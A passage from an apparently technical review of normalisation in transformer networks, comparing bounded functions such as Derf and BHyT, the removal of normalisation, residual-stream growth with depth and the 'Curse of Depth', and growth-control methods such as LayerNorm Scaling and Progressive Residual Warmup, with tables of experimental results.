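Chen and colleagues tested which properties such a function needs by training ViT-Base, an image-classifying transformer, on ImageNet. Training failed with x^(2/3), and also with no function, only the learned α, γ and β. However, log(x² + 1), with the sign of x restored, grew slowly enough to reach 82.1% accuracy. Clipping the input to between −1 and 1 and adding the learned shift gave 82.3%, the same as layer normalisation. Accuracy fell if the function was flat around zero, rose and fell again, or was far off centre. So for this model, limiting large values is essential, and the exact shape of the curve adds a few tenths of a percentage point.

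Derf was the best of the candidates, and Chen and colleagues then compared it with ordinary normalisation on other tasks:

| Task and measure | Normalisation | Dynamic Tanh | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ViT-Base (accuracy) | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| Image generation, DiT-XL/2 (FID, lower is better) | 19.94 | 20.83 | 18.92 |
| Speech, wav2vec 2.0 Base (loss) | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
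| DNA, HyenaDNA (accuracy) | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| Text, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (loss) | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

Chen and colleagues chose Derf for its results on ImageNet, so the speech, DNA and text results are a more independent test. On text, Derf only matched normalisation. Every model they tested also fitted its training data slightly less well with Derf or Dynamic Tanh than with normalisation. They conclude that the bounded functions help by limiting overfitting, since they cannot adapt to each token. Large language models train on most of their text only once or a few times, so they may gain less from this than image classifiers do.

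Byun and colleagues object that limiting what goes into a branch doesn't stop the residual stream from growing. Every branch still adds its output to the stream, and in a pre-norm layout nothing removes what has accumulated. They found that the stream grew more with depth under Dynamic Tanh than under their own alternative, Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent (BHyT), first posted in January 2026:

$$\mathrm{BHyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\kappa\, s_x}\,x\Big)$$

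Here $s_x$ is the quadratic mean of the token's values, so the function is scale-invariant again. The constant κ comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance: at most a share 1/κ² of the values can lie more than κ standard deviations from the mean. With κ = 10, at least 99% of the values inside the tanh lie between −λ and λ, where λ is around 1 or 2. To save time, the method measures $s_x$ only once per layer, before the attention branch. Before the feed-forward branch, it adds an estimate of what attention has contributed, calculated from the attention weights:

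$$s_{x'}^2 \approx s_x^2 + \frac{1}{Td}\,\|W_V W_O\|_F^2\,\frac{\lambda^2}{\kappa^2}$$

T is the number of tokens, d is the width, and $\|W_V W_O\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix that carries values through attention. The estimate assumes that attention is spread evenly over all tokens, which isn't true of real attention, but using it in a test raised training speed by 15% and left the loss almost unchanged.

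Byun and colleagues trained Llama-style language models with each method. The table shows the loss on held-out text.

| Model | RMSNorm | Dynamic Tanh | BHyT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 374 million parameters | 3.216 | 3.299 | 3.207 |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.877 | 2.894 | 2.802 |
| 3 billion parameters, shorter training | 3.180 | 3.855 | 3.107 |

BHyT also had a lower loss than peri-norm in all three comparisons. The 1-billion-parameter model generated text about 1.6% faster with BHyT than with RMSNorm, and almost 13% faster with Dynamic Tanh than with BHyT. The two smaller models were trained only once per method, so the difference of 0.009 in the first row could be chance. Dynamic Tanh's very poor result in the last row may partly reflect its settings, to which Byun and colleagues found it highly sensitive.

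The tanh may not be the main reason BHyT works. With κ = 10 and λ starting at 2 before attention and 1 before the feed-forward branch, typical values inside the tanh are around 0.2 and 0.1. Tanh is almost linear there, so the function is close to an RMSNorm with a gain of 0.2 or 0.1. Smaller branch inputs lead to smaller branch outputs, so the stream grows more slowly. The comparison lacks an RMSNorm with the same small gain, which would show how much the tanh itself contributes. The growth objection also applies to BHyT, though less strongly, because its branches still add to the stream in smaller amounts.

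### Removing normalisation after training

A different approach is to train with normalisation and remove it afterwards by replacing each normalisation layer's measured standard deviation with a constant. The layer then only multiplies by fixed numbers, which the next weight matrix can absorb, so the finished model contains no normalisation step.

Baroni and colleagues did this with GPT-2 models in 2025, removing one layer at a time during further training because removing them all at once made the model unstable. Kanavalau and colleagues removed them together but gradually. Each of their layers blends normalisation with a fixed scaling,

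$$g\,\frac{x}{r}\,\gamma + (1 - g)\,c\,x\,\tilde\gamma$$

where r is the quadratic mean of x, c is a constant matched to the average effect of normalisation, and γ and γ̃ are learned gains. The gate g starts at 1 and falls smoothly to 0. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for GPT-2 models after fine-tuning.

| GPT-2 size | Normalisation kept | All removed (Baroni) | All but the final layer removed (Kanavalau) | All removed (Kanavalau) |
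|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The increases are small, at most about 2%. The method also worked while training small models on children's stories, when the gate began to fall soon after the start. Without internal normalisation, models of 1 to 30 million parameters ended with a loss 0.7% to 1.5% higher, and the largest model generated text up to 18% faster.

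However, average loss can hide rare failures. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, Baroni and colleagues' XL model had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the original, because a very small number of sequences produced enormous losses. A fixed constant works for typical inputs, but if a token's stream is 100 times larger than usual, the branch now receives an input 100 times too large. Kanavalau and colleagues' versions had average losses of 2.53 and 2.65 on the same text, so removing normalisation doesn't always cause such large losses. They did not test the extreme activations found in much larger models.

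Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed normalisation because dividing by a measured standard deviation makes it harder to prove mathematical statements about parts of a model. His model was the size of GPT-2 but used simpler, piecewise-linear functions for attention and activation. He removed all 25 normalisation layers over 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and the loss rose by only 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. This result comes from a single run of about 1.3 billion tokens. The normalised model did not get the same additional training, so removing the layers probably raises the loss by somewhat more than this.

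### The final layer as a scale anchor

The last normalisation layer was the most delicate to remove. Kanavalau and colleagues explain this with the softmax loss. If a network scores three answers at 2, 0 and 0, and the first is correct, the loss is 0.24. Doubling all the scores to 4, 0 and 0 lowers the loss to 0.04, although the network has learned nothing new about the question.

With a final normalisation layer, training cannot get this reduction by enlarging the last hidden values, because the gradient is perpendicular to them. Without that layer, the scores are z = hW, where h is the last hidden vector and W is the output matrix. For a correctly answered example, let m be the lead of the correct answer over the runner-up and p the probability of the correct answer. Then

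$$\nabla_h \ell \cdot h \;\le\; -(1 - p)\,m \;<\; 0$$

A negative value means gradient descent makes h longer. In the example, p is 0.79 and m is 2, so the value is −0.43. This effect weakens as the model becomes more confident but never reaches zero. In the paper's experiments, the scores grew rapidly after the final layer was removed. The paper calls this growth logit chasing.

To stop this, they added a penalty that pulls the quadratic mean r of the last hidden values towards a fixed target:

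$$\lambda\,(r - r_{\text{target}})^2$$

The penalty largely stopped the growth, and the small models without any normalisation then did almost as well as those that kept the final normalisation layer. A fixed target for the scale can therefore replace much of what that layer does. Scores can still grow under either method, because training can enlarge the output matrix and, if the final normalisation layer is kept, its learned gain.

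### Training without normalisation from the start

Training a network without any normalisation is harder, and how much harder depends on how quickly a branch's output grows with its input. Gu and colleagues measure this growth with an exponent q, defined so that multiplying a large input by c multiplies the output by at most about $c^q$. A branch with normalised inputs has q = 0. Without normalisation, ordinary attention and feed-forward branches have q = 1, and gated feed-forward units have q = 2.

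Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 2, and each branch adds 1, x or x² to it. The stream leaves the range of 32-bit numbers at very different depths:

| Branch output | q | Additions until the value overflows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | More than any network could have |
| x | 1 | 127 |
| x² | 2 | 7 |

Gu and colleagues tested this in a small transformer for forecasting time series, with 24 branches and gated feed-forward units. Without normalisation, all five runs diverged. They also diverged when only the inputs to the attention scores were normalised. Normalising one of the two inputs to each gated unit lowers q to 1, and with that change all five runs finished. Those models forecast about 1% better than the fully normalised version on familiar data and just under 2% better on new data.

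A low q is not sufficient to prevent divergence, as Gu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 shows. This model has ungated feed-forward branches, so q is 1 everywhere even without normalisation. All five runs without normalisation still diverged, at very different times. Gu and colleagues restarted one run at step 6,750, shortly before it failed. Over the next 31 steps, the largest attention score (attention logit) rose from 40,000 to 6.2 billion, and then the first invalid number appeared. The residual stream stayed finite and far below the overflow limit throughout.

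An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, which are both linear functions of the stream, so doubling the stream quadruples the scores. The attention branch's output grows only in proportion to its input, but its slope can grow with the square of the input, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope. Gu and colleagues conclude that the failure came from the backward pass.

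Their measurements also suggest that the weights contributed more to the large attention scores than the stream did. At step 6,750, in the layer with the largest score, a typical token vector had a length of 50, which for a width of 768 is a quadratic mean of only 1.8. But the combined query and key weights had a largest gain of 176, compared with 4.4 in the pre-norm model. Squaring the length, multiplying by 176 and dividing by 8, the usual correction for this model's attention heads, gives a maximum possible score of about 55,000 for two such tokens, close to the 40,000 that Gu and colleagues observed. The larger stream accounts for a factor of about 3 relative to unit scale, and the larger weights account for a factor of 40 relative to the pre-norm model, so monitoring only the stream's scale would have given little warning.

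Normalising only the inputs to the queries and keys was enough to restore stability. All five runs then completed all 20,000 training steps. However, their final loss was 3.21 to 3.23, compared with 3.03 to 3.06 for pre-norm. This gap is much larger than the increases in loss from removing normalisation after training. Some attention scores were still large in these stable runs, so a large score is not by itself a sign of failure.

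For some tasks, normalisation discards information that the network needs. Gu and colleagues trained a four-layer network to predict temperatures in a battery module from the surrounding temperature, the cooling and the heat that each cell produces. They removed normalisation from the four residual branches but kept it at the network's entrance and exit. Within the training range, this version was about as accurate as one with normalised branches. When conditions went beyond that range by half its width, the average error was 15.3 degrees with normalised branches and 5.3 without.

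A wider training range increased the gap, to 24.1 degrees against 4.3. The temperature in this problem rises in proportion to the heat produced, which could favour branches whose outputs grow with their inputs. But their advantage remained when Gu and colleagues made the heat source depend nonlinearly on temperature, with errors of 17.9 and 5.3 degrees for the original training range. They suggest that a normalised branch extrapolates poorly because its output stays within fixed bounds however large its input.

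## How scale grows with depth in trained transformers

In most trained pre-norm language models, the residual stream gets larger from layer to layer. This growth can make later updates small relative to the stream. Some researchers think this is why deep layers have a weak effect in current models, although some evidence points to other causes.

### Growth by addition and growth by a constant factor

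A residual stream that starts at a scale of 1 reaches √101, or about 10, after 100 uncorrelated branch outputs of unit scale are added to it. If every output instead points in the same direction as the stream, the RMS values add and the stream ends at a scale of 101.

Partial alignment produces growth between these two extremes. If each output has a constant cosine of 0.1 with the stream, the stream's scale reaches about 18 after 100 branches, and later branches each add little more than 0.1. The next table compares the two extremes with growth by a constant factor.

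| Branches | Uncorrelated outputs | Aligned outputs | Growth of 4.5% per branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 101 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1,001 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

After 100 branches, growth by a constant factor still lies between the two additive cases, so a real model's total growth is not enough to tell which kind took place. Plotting scale against depth on a logarithmic axis distinguishes them, because growth by a constant factor gives a straight line, while additive growth flattens out.

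If branch outputs stay at unit scale, each update becomes smaller relative to the stream as depth increases. At the hundredth branch, the relative update size is 0.01 if the outputs are aligned and 0.1 if they are uncorrelated. For the stream to grow by a constant factor per layer, the outputs must grow with it. An uncorrelated output must be 30% as large as the stream to enlarge it by 4.5%, whether the stream's scale is 1 or 1,000. Relative updates therefore need not shrink when the stream grows exponentially.

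*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that under peri-norm, the average size of the stream's values grows at most linearly with depth, and their variance at most quadratically, as in the aligned column. Pre-norm has no such limit, because a branch with large enough weights can produce an output of any size.

### Measured growth rates

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model from 2019, the stream of a typical token grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. This measurement dates from 2023. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives figures for three models, two of them more recent:

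| Model | Growth factor per layer | Total growth over the layers analysed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.111 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.077 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.326 | 4.4 |

These are not growth rates for whole models. At 1.326 per layer, a 4.4-fold increase takes only about five layers, and Qwen3-8B has 36. Growth can also be uneven across layers. In GPT-2 small, compounding 1.111 over all 12 layers would give only a 3.5-fold increase, so some layers must contribute more than the typical one.

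In some transformers, the residual stream hardly grows over most of the depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that the first and last layers of Pythia-410M, a small open model, change the length of the residual stream vector considerably, while the middle layers change it little.

Much of the growth comes from training. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) tracked the variance in a pre-norm model with 130 million parameters. It stayed fairly stable in the early layers but rose substantially in the deep layers after about 2,000 training steps, reaching 175 in the last layer, a root mean square of about 13. In a small image transformer without the usual learned multipliers on its branches, the variance passed 3,000, a root mean square of about 55.

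Kim and colleagues contrast the exponential growth they see in pre-norm transformers with the linear growth of variance in convolutional networks that normalise their branch inputs. Variance grows linearly when the branches add uncorrelated outputs of constant size, whereas exponential growth requires outputs that get larger with depth.

### How growth weakens an update

Because of normalisation, pre-norm layers respond far more to the direction of the stream than to its scale, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out. A useful measure of a branch's effect is therefore the angle by which it turns the stream. For an output of size b at right angles to a stream of size r, the angle is

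$$\theta = \arctan\frac{b}{r}$$

If a branch's output is perpendicular to the residual stream, an output of scale 1 turns a stream of scale 1 by 45 degrees, a stream of scale 10 by 5.7 degrees and a stream of scale 100 by 0.57 degrees. Turning the stream of scale 10 by 45 degrees would take an output of scale 10. Any part of the output parallel to the stream changes the stream's length but doesn't turn it.

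In the uncorrelated example, the first 25 branches rotate the stream by a total of about 460 degrees, counting every turn even if a later one partly reverses it. All 100 branches rotate it by about 1,030 degrees, which is only 2.2 times as much rotation from four times as many branches.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* reports a similar pattern in trained pre-norm models with 18 to 40 layers, where total rotation grew more slowly than depth. The deeper models were also narrower, to keep the number of parameters the same, so depth was not the only difference.

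The Pythia models behave differently. Liu and colleagues found that the first and last layers of Pythia-410M turn the stream by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers each turn it by about 26 degrees (0.45 radians). Even the middle layers' changes are sizeable, because turning a vector by 26 degrees without changing its length takes an update 45% as large as the vector, part of which cancels what is already there.

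Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle by which each middle layer turned the stream was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Growth by addition does not predict this, because in the simple example the tenth branch turns the stream by the same angle whether 10 or 1,000 branches follow it. The total rotation seems to be similar in shallow and deep Pythia models, which suggests that training adjusts the size of each step to the number of layers.

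### Why later branches do not fully compensate

A pre-norm branch could offset the growth of the stream by producing larger outputs, but because its input always has a standard size, it would need larger weights. Most language models train with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and Csordás and colleagues note that this discourages the necessary weight growth. Making an output ten times larger through the branch's final weight matrix alone would multiply the sum of that matrix's squared weights by 100.

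The second obstacle is that normalising a branch's input removes the scale of each token's stream. Suppose two tokens have streams that point in the same direction, one with a scale of 5 and the other 20. If attention also draws on the same tokens for both, the branch receives identical inputs and writes identical outputs. An output of scale 5 at right angles to the stream turns the first token's stream by 45 degrees and the second's by 14. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* argues that a branch can therefore match the stream's scale only on average over tokens, and proposes a network that tracks the scale separately.

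Weight decay does not completely prevent later branches from producing larger outputs, however. Developers usually exempt the learned gains of normalisation layers from it, and a larger gain in front of a feed-forward branch increases that branch's output. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, found that these gains tend to grow with depth in 16 pretrained language models. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs of both kinds of branch grow at about the same rate as the stream over much of the network, although the attention outputs seem to fall behind from about layer 30. Later branches therefore compensate to some extent for the stream's growth. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the outputs grew more slowly than the stream.

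### The theory behind the Curse of Depth

Sun and colleagues observe that deeper layers in current language models contribute significantly less than earlier ones, and call this the "Curse of Depth". They argue that pre-norm is the root cause because it lets the variance of the residual stream grow with depth, and a large variance makes each layer close to the identity function.

The first part assumes that the values in the stream and the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. It then proceeds as follows:

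1. The variance after a layer is the old variance, plus the variances of the two branch outputs, plus terms for any correlation between the outputs and the stream.
2. The branch variances depend only on the weights, so the proof treats them as constants.
3. For a large stream, the correlation terms matter most. With the constants set to one, the variance σ² changes by a factor of 1 + 1/σ at each layer.
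4. Multiplying these factors over all L layers gives a variance that grows at least in proportion to L and at most exponentially.

The exponential bound is very loose because it uses the first layer's factor at every layer, although the factor approaches one as σ grows. If the variance starts at 1, the first factor is 2, so the bound doubles at every layer. Recomputing the factor at each layer gives much smaller numbers. The table also shows the result without the correlation terms.

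| Layer | Variance without correlation | Variance from the formula | Exponential limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 17 | 128 |
| 16 | 16 | 64 | 32,768 |
| 32 | 32 | 250 | 2.1 billion |

Under the formula, the variance grows roughly with the square of the depth, so the scale grows linearly, as it does when branch outputs are partly aligned. If the outputs were strictly independent, the correlation terms would vanish and the variance would grow only linearly. The proof therefore does not explain exponential growth in real models. To explain it, the proof would have to let branch outputs grow with depth, which would also weaken the conclusion that later updates become negligible.

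The second part concerns the Jacobian of a layer, the matrix of slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For one pre-norm branch f, with normalisation N, it is

$$\frac{\partial x_{\text{new}}}{\partial x} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial N(x)}\,\frac{\partial N(x)}{\partial x}$$

The identity matrix I comes from the stream passing straight through. The slope of the normalisation layer is proportional to 1/σ, so if the branch's own slope stays the same, the second term shrinks as the stream grows. Deep layers should therefore be closer to the identity, though larger weights or gains can offset this by increasing the branch's slope.

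Sun and colleagues also derive a limit for the whole network:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_L}{\partial x_1}\right\|_2 \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_\ell} + \frac{B}{\sigma_\ell^2}\right)$$

The left side is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a small change in the first layer's input, and A and B are constants. If the variance grows exponentially, the product stays below a fixed number at any depth. For example, if A = 1, B = 0 and the scale starts at 1 and doubles at every layer, the product never exceeds 4.8. Sun and colleagues conclude that very deep layers must be nearly identity functions.

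An upper limit on amplification rules out exploding gradients, which is usually an advantage, but it does not by itself imply that each layer is close to the identity. For example, a layer that rotates every vector by 90 degrees changes its input substantially but preserves its length, so a stack of 100 such layers amplifies nothing.

Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence by computing Jacobians for LLaMA2-7B. In deep layers, the diagonal entries dominate and the rest are almost zero. This pattern can make a layer seem to do less than it does. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, random off-diagonal entries of about 0.005 look like zero next to a diagonal of ones, but together they can alter a small change in the input by 30% of its size. They also averaged the matrices over tokens, which cancels entries whose sign differs from token to token.

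### Evidence from removing layers

Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without further training, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing an early layer lowered the score severely, while removing a deep one, particularly after the 18th, usually changed it little and occasionally improved it. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model tested on reading comprehension, deep layers mattered more than early ones.

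The angular distance between the residual stream at two layers is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so 0 means the same direction and 0.5 means a right angle. In DeepSeek-7B this distance fell below 0.2 after layer 18, and in Qwen3-8B nearly half the layers were within 0.2 of the preceding ones. In LLaMA2-13B it approached zero over the last third of the network.

The result for LLaMA2-13B is the strongest, because a distance of 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees. An update at right angles to the residual stream would have to be 73% as large as the stream to turn it that far, so a distance below 0.2 doesn't by itself show that a layer is idle.

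BERT differs from the other models in much more than the position of its normalisation layers, so Sun and colleagues trained two language models with 130 million parameters that differed only in that position. In the pre-norm model, neighbouring deep layers were very similar, and removing most layers after the first barely affected the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In the post-norm model, the early layers were similar to each other and could be removed with little effect.

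This is good evidence that the placement of normalisation affects where the weak layers are, but weaker evidence about how much capacity pre-norm wastes, since the post-norm model also had layers it could do without. In Sun and colleagues' main comparison at this size, both types trained about equally well, with perplexities of 26.7 for pre-norm and 27.0 for post-norm. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) Their post-norm models failed to train at 250 million parameters and above, so a similar test was not possible.

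ARC-Easy is also an insensitive test for such small models. Srivastava and Kanan trained a pre-norm model of similar size that scored 35%. Guessing gives about 25%, so the score has little room to drop.

### Late layers that refine a prediction

A layer can be useful even if removing it rarely changes the chosen answer. Csordás and colleagues examined the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school maths problems. The relative update size was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Adding unit-scale outputs cannot explain this drop, since it would reduce the relative update size by only about 1% from layer 40 to layer 41.

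The direction of the updates changed at the same point. Through much of the first half, the layers' outputs tended to point partly against the stream, which removes existing information. In the second half, they tended to point along it, which strengthens that information. Updates aligned with the stream enlarge it faster and turn it less, so the layers' behavior in the second half may be a cause of the growth as well as a consequence.

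Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on later layers, but it changed the predicted probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Skipping a second-half layer only for earlier tokens had almost no effect on the predictions for later tokens. The late layers therefore matter mainly for the token the model is about to predict.

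To see how the prediction develops, they applied the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. These predictions began to approach the final ones at about the point where the relative updates became smaller. They conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines next-token probabilities. This can also explain why removing a deep layer lowers the MMLU score so little, since small changes in probability affect the score only if they change which answer ranks first.

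*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process as "guess-then-refine". In early layers, the top predictions are mostly very common words, which serve as statistical guesses until the model has used more of the context. The paper also reports that the first token of a multi-token answer needs more layers than the rest.

Refinement does not mean that the model uses its depth well. Csordás and colleagues looked for signs that harder problems use more layers, with a depth score that averages the layer numbers l, each weighted by the layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

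$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score did not rise for harder maths problems or for questions that needed more steps to answer. They also fitted linear maps from every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to every layer of a 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. They consider it wasteful to use half the network for fine adjustments to probabilities.

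### Similar layers that average out errors

Liu and colleagues offer a different reason why neighbouring layers can be similar and still useful. If several layers estimate the same correction with different errors, adding their outputs cancels part of the error. If the errors are independent, averaging twice as many estimates halves the mean squared error.

Their evidence comes partly from about 200 training results for the Chinchilla family of language models. They separated the loss into parts that depend on width, depth and the amount of data, and found that the depth part falls as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with halving whenever the depth doubles. In the Pythia models, the updates of neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, which fits averaging better than a series of small steps along a smooth path. They note that this measurement is not conclusive on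 its own, and used small artificial networks to help separate the two explanations.

By this account, removing one middle layer does little harm because the others make nearly the same correction, but removing many would raise the loss. Liu and colleagues still consider the arrangement inefficient, since averaging across layers reduces errors much more slowly than layers that build on each other's results might. Their explanation doesn't depend on the growing residual stream suppressing later layers.

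### Changing how a model uses its depth

In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested models that start shallow and gain layers during training. They used two methods, MIDAS and LIDAS, which periodically copy four layers from the middle of the network and insert the copies there until the model reaches full depth. They compared both with ordinary training of a 24-layer pre-norm model with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. If pre-norm by itself made deep layers ineffective, changing how the same architecture is trained should matter little.

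For each layer, Kapl and colleagues trained a small adapter that converts the stream into a prediction, then tested the adapters on a simple variable-tracking task. The ordinary model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while both grown models kept improving until the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores, and skipping their late layers hurt their performance more.

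| Measure | Ordinary training | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Accuracy on maths word problems | 13.8% | 16.1% | 18.6% |

Whether pre-norm makes late layers dispensable therefore depends on how the model is trained. All three models have nearly the same loss on held-out text, so using the late layers more did not improve general language modelling, though it did help with maths problems. This fits the view that the late layers of ordinary models already help predict text.

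Kapl and colleagues also tested LayerNorm Scaling, which Sun and colleagues proposed to slow the growth of the stream. If the Curse of Depth account is right, the method should make deep layers more important. It did in Sun and colleagues' 130-million-parameter model, where removing deep layers did more damage with the method than without it. But in Kapl and colleagues' models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the depth score was lower and predictions settled earlier than in ordinary pre-norm models. The studies used different measures and amounts of training, so neither result refutes the other. Still, slower growth does not reliably lead to greater use of deep layers.

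Faster growth need not be harmful. At 1.3 billion parameters, a model using Srivastava and Kanan's LayerRoPE had four times the residual stream variance of an ordinary pre-norm model and a lower loss. The method also learns to enlarge the outputs of later branches, so their updates need not shrink relative to the stream.

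## Methods that control growth along the residual stream

Designers can limit the residual stream's growth by changing the initial weights, the inputs and outputs of the branches, or how the network adds those outputs together. Some methods change only the stream's absolute scale, while others also change how much each branch contributes. One recent method, LayerRoPE, improves training while making the stream larger.

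### Smaller initial weights

The simplest approach shrinks the initial weights of the last matrix in every branch. A transformer with L layers has 2L branches. Scaled initialisation, which dates back to GPT-2, divides these weights by √(2L) in every layer. Depth-scaled initialisation divides them by √(2l), where l is the layer's index.

Suppose the branches would otherwise add uncorrelated outputs with a quadratic mean of 1. Scaled initialisation reduces each output's mean square to 1/(2L), so all the branches together add 1 to the stream's mean square, whatever the depth. Under depth-scaled initialisation, the two branches of layer l together add 1/l, and the total grows only logarithmically. A stream that starts at 1 then ends at these scales:

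| Layers | No scaling | Depth-scaled | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 14.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Nothing preserves these scales once training begins. In Sun and colleagues' model with 130 million parameters, the last layer's variance rose to about 175 despite scaled initialisation. In their short training runs, scaled initialisation lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 26.04, while the depth-scaled version raised it slightly, to 26.95.

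Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining*, trained for much longer, on 50 billion tokens, and tuned the learning rate for each configuration. Neither form of initialisation changed perplexity by more than 0.12. The benefit of smaller initial weights may therefore be mostly temporary, or tuning the learning rate may provide most of the same benefit.

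### LayerNorm Scaling

Sun and colleagues' own method, LayerNorm Scaling, shrinks the normalised input to each branch throughout training:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + F\Big(\frac{N(x)}{\sqrt{l}}\Big)$$

In layer 16, the branches receive inputs a quarter of the usual size. If the weights stay the same, attention values shrink by a factor of 4, attention scores by a factor of 16, and the outputs of gated feed-forward units by a factor of roughly 16 or more. The learned gains can change the ratio between layers' input sizes, so the method doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays fixed.

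LayerNorm Scaling kept the last layer's variance at about 25 instead of 175. It lowered perplexity at every model size Sun and colleagues tried, for example from 17.02 to 15.71 at 1 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, the loss after 20 billion tokens fell from 2.69 to 2.50. LayerNorm Scaling worked less well when combined with scaled initialisation than alone, so they recommend removing scaled initialisation.

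The factor's position matters. Putting it before the normalisation layer gave a perplexity of 26.97, compared with 26.73 for ordinary pre-norm and 25.76 for the proposed position. Normalisation should cancel a factor placed before it, so the gap between the first two figures probably shows roughly how much results vary between runs.

Multiplying the stream itself by 1/√l after each addition made training diverge. Doing this once in each of 12 layers shrinks the initial token values by a factor of √(12!), or about 22,000, so each new output outweighs everything that came before it.

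Training can also undo much of the scaling. Srivastava and Kanan measured the combined effect of the fixed factor and the learned gains in a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters. The fixed factor alone would reduce the last layer's input to 0.2 of the first layer's, but the combined multiplier in front of the attention branches never fell below about 0.75 of its initial value. The evidence that scaling lowers the loss is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so because deep layers need permanently smaller inputs.

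### Normalising branch outputs

Peri-norm normalises each branch's output as well as its input, so uncorrelated outputs add a steady amount to the stream's variance. Kim and colleagues also show how this protects the gradient. In a pre-norm feed-forward branch, the gradient for the last weight matrix is proportional to the length of h, the vector of hidden values that enter this matrix. With peri-norm, the gradient is at most

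$$\frac{4\,\gamma\sqrt{D}\,\|h\|}{\|a\|}$$

where a is the branch's output before the second normalisation, D is the width and γ is the learned gain. If h becomes 100 times larger, a usually does too, so the limit hardly changes.

The experiments used models trained on 30 billion tokens with five random seeds, after a search for suitable learning rates. Peri-norm lowered the loss from 3.43 to 3.34 at 400 million parameters and from 3.29 to 3.18 at 1.5 billion. At the larger size, the average benchmark score rose from 53.7% to 56.6%. Scores also varied less between seeds, which supports the claim that peri-norm makes training more stable.

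A learned gain follows the second normalisation, so the size of a branch's contribution can still vary. In Srivastava and Kanan's peri-norm model with 1.3 billion parameters, this gain grew about threefold from the first layer to the last. If the gains stayed equal, late updates would shrink relative to the stream, because the stream grows as outputs accumulate. Peri-norm prevents extremely large branch outputs, but it doesn't give every branch the same relative influence.

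### Progressive Residual Warmup

Progressive Residual Warmup, or ProRes, limits growth early in training and then removes the limit. Chen, Xu and colleagues multiply each branch's output by a factor that starts at 0 and rises to 1, more slowly in deeper layers:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha(l,t)\,F(N(x)), \qquad \alpha(l,t) = \min\Big(\frac{t}{T\,l},\,1\Big)$$

Here t is the training step and T is usually 1,000. At step 6,000, the factor is 1 in layer 6, 0.5 in layer 12 and 0.25 in layer 24. By step 24,000, it is 1 in every layer of a 24-layer model, which is then an ordinary pre-norm network.

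This comparison also provides a common test of the methods described so far. The table gives perplexity, with peri-norm applied to the branches only.

| Method | 130 million | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion with ProRes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 14.67 | 12.36 | 10.32 | 9.86 |
| Scaled initialisation | 14.63 | 12.29 | 10.30 | 9.84 |
| Depth-scaled initialisation | 14.62 | 12.24 | 10.32 | 9.85 |
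| Peri-norm | 14.55 | 11.97 | 10.16 | 9.94 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 14.45 | 11.74 | 9.93 | 9.89 |

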